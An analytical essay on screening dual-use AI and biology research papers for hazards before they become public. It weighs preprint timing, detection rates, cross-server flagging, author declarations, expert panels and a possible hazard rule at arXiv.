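A screener, whether a person or a program, can keep a hazardous paper from the public only if it checks the paper before it is public. AI researchers have often already posted their papers on arXiv or on their employer's website by then. The papers that internal reviewers miss also tend to be the ones whose danger is hardest to see, so outside checks probably catch only a small share of them. Outside checks help more when a paper had no internal review, or when managers published it despite a warning.

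### How many papers are public before review

Nobody seems to have measured what share of all machine learning papers appear on arXiv before a conference or journal reviews them. The best evidence comes from single conferences. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) found arXiv versions of 14,012 of the roughly 28,000 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, or about half. That count includes papers posted after the decision. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang et al., 2021) found 1,158 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2020 on arXiv, and 948 of these (82%) were there before the conference announced its decisions. For 2020 alone the share was 91%.

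These figures suggest that about 40% of ICLR submissions were public before a decision, although the two studies cover different years. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) looks at earlier stages and finds that, at ICML in 2023, over 25% of papers were on arXiv before the submission deadline and over 50% before their authors received reviews. These percentages appear to cover only papers matched to an arXiv posting, so the shares of all submissions would be lower. But the papers posted before the deadline would have been public before even an instant ethics review.

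The usual claim that most machine learning results appear first on arXiv is therefore hard to prove from conference submissions. It may still be true, because matching papers by title misses some that were renamed, and many arXiv papers never appear at a conference. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv are eventually published in peer-reviewed venues. For some of the rest, arXiv's moderators may be the only outsiders who ever check the paper. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) reports that most published computer science papers on arXiv were posted there before publication.

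Security researchers post preprints less often. *TopVenues* (2026) compared 2,537 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and 2025 with arXiv's cryptography and security category, and found preprints of 742 (29.2%). This is probably an undercount, since a paper on attacking a language model might be in a machine learning category instead. Half of the preprints appeared at least 154 days (about five months) before the start of the month in which the conference was held.

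Authors also seem to be posting earlier than before. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 academics who work on AI or on how people interact with computers, and nine described preprinting as a norm in their community. One, who publishes at the ACL conferences, used to wait until a paper was accepted before posting it. ACL had required authors to stay anonymous for a period before submission, which ruled out preprints, but it has dropped the rule. Another interviewee said her former adviser in biotechnology had not let her post her master's thesis on a preprint server. A biologist who moves into AI may therefore work on the same hazards in a field that expects much faster release.

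Laboratories also release some work only on their own websites, as technical reports or blog posts. Nobody appears to have counted these, and all the figures above would omit them because those figures start from conference papers or arXiv. If the developer of the AI agent that breaks into computer networks described it only in a report on the company's site, no moderator, editor or ethics reviewer would see the report before the public did. The company could take it down within minutes if someone noticed a danger, faster than any venue would act, but the people who approved the report would probably have to agree.

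### Why a later refusal can't recall a paper

Readers and search engines begin copying a paper as soon as arXiv announces it. If the authors later withdraw the paper, arXiv adds a notice but keeps the earlier version available. Readers can also download the source files for most papers, which sometimes contain passages that the authors cut from the finished text. An author who posts a revised paper to hide a dangerous method might therefore leave the method available in both the earlier version and the source files.

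More than 17,800 Twitter users mentioned the withdrawn preprint that compared the new coronavirus with HIV, according to Undark's *In the Race to Crack Covid-19, Scientists Bypass Peer Review* (2020). Coda Story reported that Luc Montagnier, a Nobel laureate, repeatedly cited it to support a conspiracy theory. Other scientists could at least explain why that paper was wrong, but they could not refute a dangerous method that works, and any copy of it would be as useful as the original.

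People who want to misuse research may also be patient. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. He copied methods from peer-reviewed journal articles, though the group never managed a large-scale anthrax attack. Someone like him could use a hazardous paper years after it appeared, so a conference's rejection five months after the preprint would hardly affect him.

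A late refusal can still keep back code, weights or data that the preprint left out, but many authors post everything at once.

### An invented example of timing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that internal reviewers miss 100 hazardous papers. Of these, 80 appear first on arXiv, 15 on company sites and 5 at a venue that screens for hazards before publishing. Its screeners notice 40% of the hazardous papers they see and act effectively on half of those, for example by getting the authors to remove the dangerous details. The venue therefore acts effectively on one of the 100 papers (5 × 0.4 × 0.5).

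| First public appearance | Hazardous papers | Stopped now | Stopped if arXiv used the same check |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 80 | 0 | 16 |
| Company sites | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A venue that screens | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 1 | 17 |

If the venue doubled its detection rate to 80%, it would stop two papers. Even if it noticed every hazard and always acted effectively, it would stop only five. The same mediocre check at arXiv would bring the total stopped to 17, because it would cover many more papers. Better ethics review at conferences might therefore do very little about hazards, even if it is worthwhile for other reasons.

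The conference figures suggest that 80 papers appearing first on arXiv may be too many if the authors intend to submit to a conference. If 50 appeared first on arXiv and 35 at venues that screened, the venues would stop seven and arXiv could stop another ten. The total would still be 17, but venues would account for much more of it. This version is generous in a different way, because it assumes that all 35 papers went to venues that screen, and only about a fifth of AI journals have a dual-use policy. The 15 papers on company sites would get through in either version.

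### Why missed papers are harder to catch

A detection rate of 40% is also optimistic for papers that have already passed an internal review. In a second invented example, an organisation writes 100 hazardous papers. The danger is obvious in 60 of them, perhaps because they name a nerve agent. It is obscure in the other 40, which might include a paper on a medical model that could also be used on harmful viruses. Internal reviewers catch 90% of the obvious papers and 20% of the obscure ones. A venue's screeners, who know less about the work, would catch 80% and 10%.

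| | Obvious | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous papers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Internal reviewers catch | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Internal reviewers miss | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| The venue catches, of those missed | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8 |

If the venue screened all 100 papers, it would catch 52 (48 obvious and 4 obscure). But it sees only the 38 that internal reviewers missed, and 32 of those are obscure. It catches 8 of the 38, or 21%. Someone who tested the venue's screeners on a typical set of hazardous papers would measure a 52% catch rate and could easily expect them to catch half of what internal review had missed.

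The first example looks worse at this lower rate. A venue that noticed 21% of its five hazardous papers and acted effectively on half of those would stop about 0.5 papers. If arXiv used the same check, the total would be about nine instead of 17.

The 21% estimate is based on the assumption that, within each group, the venue is as likely to catch a paper the internal reviewers missed as one they caught. But the two sets of reviewers may make the same mistakes. If both had trained in machine learning and neither had worked with viruses, both would probably miss the danger in the gene-therapy model. The venue could then catch even fewer than 21% of the papers that internal review missed.

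### What outsiders add

An outside check catches more of what internal review missed when its screeners know different things from the authors' colleagues. Suppose the venue employed biosecurity specialists who caught 40% of the obscure papers but only 60% of the obvious ones, because they were unfamiliar with computing. It would still catch 52 of the original 100, but it would catch about 16 of the 38 that internal reviewers missed, or 43%, which is twice as many as before. A venue that wants to complement internal review should therefore look for expertise that AI companies lack, even if its screeners then catch no more papers overall.

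Outsiders also have less to gain from publication. A company may want a paper to attract staff or customers, and its reviewers may have to argue with the people who set their pay. RAND's working paper relies heavily on researchers and their managers to regulate themselves, but it acknowledges that this can fall short, so it adds an independent entity to review their judgements. arXiv's volunteers gain nothing when a particular AI company publishes a paper. Journal editors and conference chairs are less detached, since they want to publish important papers.

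This independence matters most when someone inside the organisation has already noticed the danger. If managers overruled their reviewers on ten of the 54 obvious papers in the example, the venue's screeners would catch eight of the ten. If the venue sees these papers before they are public, they are much easier to catch than the ones internal reviewers missed.

Many authors have no internal review at all. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) cites an index that found appropriate oversight of dual-use research on especially dangerous pathogens in only 1% of countries. An independent programmer who trains a biological AI model at home is even less likely to have a review committee. Suppose that authors without internal review wrote another 100 hazardous papers with the same mixture of obvious and obscure dangers. The venue would catch 52 of them, compared with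 8 of the 38 it receives from authors with internal review. Outside screening would therefore work fairly well as a first check but poorly as a second one.

Musunuri and colleagues point out that many dual-use concerns become apparent only when scientists write up their findings for publication, although people should ideally identify them earlier. An internal committee that approved a project at the start may never have seen the final results, whereas a venue screens the finished text, which may describe a capability that nobody expected when the work began.

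### When authors take a refused paper elsewhere

Richard Sever, bioRxiv's co-founder, told NSABB that screening deals with dangerous preprints, but "everything can get published somewhere". Sever (2023), in *Responsible Stewardship of Preprints*, also warned about outlets that don't vet papers at all. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some form of screening before posting. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* adds that not all of this screening covered dual use or safety.

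Authors usually care about a journal's reputation. Smith and Sandbrink argue that authors have little reason to prefer one preprint server to another, so little stops them from choosing one that will post the paper immediately. That may understate the appeal of arXiv, where machine learning researchers expect to find new work. An author refused by arXiv would lose some readers by posting elsewhere, but could still share a link on social media.

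At least one paper that bioRxiv refused, because of public health concerns according to Smith and Sandbrink, later appeared on arXiv. It was probably the same paper as one described in Caixin's *Preprint Platforms Tighten Rules to Deter Bad Coronavirus Research* (2020), a manuscript that relied solely on computer work to predict treatments for COVID-19. A co-founder of bioRxiv confirmed that it had decided to block such papers because many made claims that seemed too speculative. There is no sign that anyone could have used this paper as a weapon, but a hazardous one could easily have reached arXiv in the same way.

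In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research* (2012), the security technologist Bruce Schneier also argued that if *Science* or *Nature* had refused the H5N1 bird flu papers, someone else would have published them. He may well have been right about those two papers, which were already famous. But a little-known author who first learns that a method is dangerous when a screener objects might prefer to change the paper, as some authors have done when editors raised a concern.

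A rejected paper can still become influential. Su and colleagues followed 1,527 papers submitted to ICML in 2023. Over the next 16 months, 22 of them received more than 150 citations, including seven that ICML had not accepted. Reviewers presumably turned those seven down for ordinary scientific reasons.

In the first invented example, if half of the 17 stopped papers appeared elsewhere unchanged, the number stopped would fall to eight or nine, which is still much better than one. Resubmission makes screening at arXiv less effective, but screening would be pointless only if nearly all the stopped papers were released elsewhere.

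### Holding a paper that another server has flagged

Smith and Sandbrink propose that if one preprint server flags an article as potentially concerning, the others agree not to post it until it has been through appropriate peer review. There are few prominent servers compared with the number of journals, so relatively few organisations would have to agree. Smith and Sandbrink name bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv, OSF Preprints and preprints.org.

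They don't describe how this would work, but a simple version would need a confidential list. When bioRxiv declined a paper as hazardous, it would add the paper's title, the authors' names and a digital fingerprint of the text to the list. arXiv's software would compare new submissions with the list and hold any that matched. Authors could change the title and reword the abstract, so a person would have to check close matches.

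Preprint servers already cooperate to some extent. According to a secondhand account on a forum, Sever said that screening for dual-use papers was desirable and already happened to an extent, and that arXiv and his own servers communicated regularly. In *The Story behind the Science* (January 2026), Sever recalls many conversations with arXiv staff about aligning policies and processes. Such conversations are different from sharing information about individual manuscripts, and neither arXiv nor openRxiv has publicly said that it would hold a paper because the other had refused it.

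A shared hold would also spread one server's mistakes. If it had existed in 2020 and covered every refusal on public health grounds, it might have kept the computational COVID-19 paper off all the major servers. arXiv's moderators, who are more used to purely computational work, could reasonably have disagreed with bioRxiv. The servers could reduce this problem by sharing only refusals over misuse, along with the reasons. A flag would then require the second server to have an expert look at the paper before reaching its own decision.

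Because peer review would end the hold, the servers would have to say which kinds of review they accepted. They could ask the journal for a short statement that someone had considered misuse.

Smith and Sandbrink recognise that authors also need a reason to use the servers that screen, and suggest that funders, institutions and possibly journals encourage or require them to do so. This could work for a university scientist with a government grant, but it would have little effect on a company that pays for its own research and can publish it on its own website.

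### Asking authors to declare hazards

Smith and Sandbrink also want servers to reject papers whose authors don't declare that their research has no dual-use potential. This would add little work for the servers. If the declaration had added one minute to each of arXiv's 42,152 submissions in October 2026, authors would have spent about 700 extra hours in total, but arXiv's staff would have had to read only the worrying answers.

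The authors who most need an outside check would often answer honestly that they knew of no danger. RAND's form for its own researchers has a similar weakness, because those who answer "no" to the opening question can skip the next three. RAND partly makes up for this by repeating the assessment during the project and at the end and comparing the answers, whereas a preprint server usually handles a paper only once.

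A strict declaration would also put candid authors at a disadvantage, because admitting to a possible misuse would risk rejection and ticking the box without thinking would not. A server would learn more by asking what the work could help someone do and whether anyone outside the research team had checked it for misuse. It could then screen papers without such a check first.

Smith and Sandbrink warn that researchers with badly documented or fabricated data could invent security concerns to avoid sharing it. A server that let authors withhold material for safety reasons would therefore need someone to review that material in confidence.

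### A shared panel of experts

A specialist has to judge the papers that declarations, flags and automated triage pick out. No server is likely to employ specialists in virology, chemistry, computer attacks and surveillance, but several could share a panel. In 2008, journal editors asked for an international board of this kind.

The panel's cost depends mostly on how many papers the servers refer. If arXiv had referred one submission in a thousand in October 2026, the panel would have received 42 papers. If two experts had each spent four hours on every paper, the reviews would have taken 336 hours that month, or about two full-time jobs. At one referral in a hundred, the panel would have needed about 20 full-time staff. A panel is therefore affordable only if the servers send it few false alarms. It would also need someone to manage referrals and find substitutes for members with conflicts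 of interest.

Qualified reviewers may be harder to find than money. Smith and Sandbrink think a lack of experts in the risks of biological research may be a key bottleneck, and they suggest that funders interested in biosecurity support the people who do such reviews. The panel would also need people who understand AI models, many of whom work for AI companies. A specialist from a rival company would have the expertise but also a reason to delay the paper.

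The United States has tried something similar. RAND's working paper relays an argument that NSABB was originally meant to give technical help with difficult dual-use experiments on request, but that people rarely consulted it and it stopped offering this help after the H5N1 dispute. A new panel could also go mostly unused if moderators had no clear instructions to consult it, or if every referral took months.

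Delay is a serious objection in a field where authors worry that someone else will publish first. Several academics whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed gave this worry as a reason for preprinting. A server could reduce the harm by holding only referred papers, setting a deadline for the panel and dating a cleared paper from the day of submission. Authors would then keep their claim to priority but still lose a few weeks of readers. The server would also need a rule for missed deadlines. Posting the paper automatically would protect authors from a slow panel, but it would let through the hardest cases, which take longest to judge.

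### A hazard criterion at arXiv

arXiv could add a sentence to its published grounds for declining a paper, saying that it may refuse work that would give substantial and immediate help to someone trying to cause serious harm. Smith and Sandbrink thought that the lack of such a rule might be an important gap, partly because arXiv accepts biology. arXiv already has the power to refuse such papers, so the main effect would be to make moderators think about misuse and tell them whom to contact.

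Words such as "substantial" and "serious" are vague, and moderators would interpret them differently. Experience at bioRxiv suggests that a vague rule may also have little effect. In 2021 its submission guide said that it screened for material that might pose a "health or biosecurity risk", but Smith and Sandbrink found that it had posted several papers on engineering viruses, which suggested to them a fairly permissive standard. Those decisions may have been right, since such methods can help scientists make vaccines, but an outsider can't tell without a more detailed standard.

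A precise rule has problems too. medRxiv had historically declined work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but it began accepting papers on the COVID-19 virus because scientists urgently needed to know about new variants. A fixed list of forbidden subjects would have blocked those papers. RAND's method is more flexible. Reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, then use a grid to convert the two scores into one of four risk categories. The scores still depend on judgement, but scoring probability and impact separately shows whether reviewers disagree about how likely a harm is or how bad it would be.

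arXiv could publish a short rule and give its moderators a longer set of confidential examples. The examples would need regular revision, because a capability that seems alarming one year may be freely available the next, and refusing a paper that adds nothing to public tools would inconvenience its authors for no benefit.

Some people would call any such rule censorship. Sever recalls that during the pandemic, some critics called his team dangerous and irresponsible while others called them censors. The objection has merit in AI research, where openness can protect people as well as endanger them. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes a disagreement between researchers who want more restraint and others who think publishing harmful uses raises awareness and helps people build defences. If arXiv refused every paper on attacking AI systems, companies would learn about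 fewer flaws. A company might also welcome a rule that kept embarrassing findings about its products off arXiv.

The burden of proof should therefore be on whoever wants to refuse a paper. arXiv could require two specialists to agree that the work would help an attacker substantially more than existing public sources would, and that a redacted version or managed access wouldn't solve the problem. It would also need to tell authors the general reason for a refusal and let them respond.

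A refusal can also draw attention to the paper. Even if arXiv kept refusals confidential, an angry author could post the paper on social media as research that arXiv didn't want people to see. Asking for a specific change before refusing a paper would give authors less reason to protest. If most large servers screened for hazards, rejected papers might also collect on a small one that didn't, and someone looking for dangerous methods would know where to search.

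Screening everything would take a lot of work, and moderators already have too much to do. A trial in one subject would be much easier. *TopVenues* collected 27,749 preprints from arXiv's cryptography and security category for 2022 to 2026, an average of roughly 500 a month. If moderators referred one in a hundred, specialists would receive about five papers a month. The specialists could start as advisers only, recording which papers they would have held while arXiv posted them as usual. This would not stop any papers at first, but it would show arXiv how often the specialists agreed and how long their reviews took before arXiv let those reviews delay anyone's work.

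Many of the people who propose such checks would rather catch hazards earlier. Sever recommended oversight of grants and more oversight by institutions, and *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* suggests that institutions and journals review high-consequence methods before submission. Earlier checks would also cover papers bound for company sites, but only if the company had to accept a check it didn't control. Grant conditions and arXiv rules can't impose such a check on a company that pays for its own research and publishes it on its own website.
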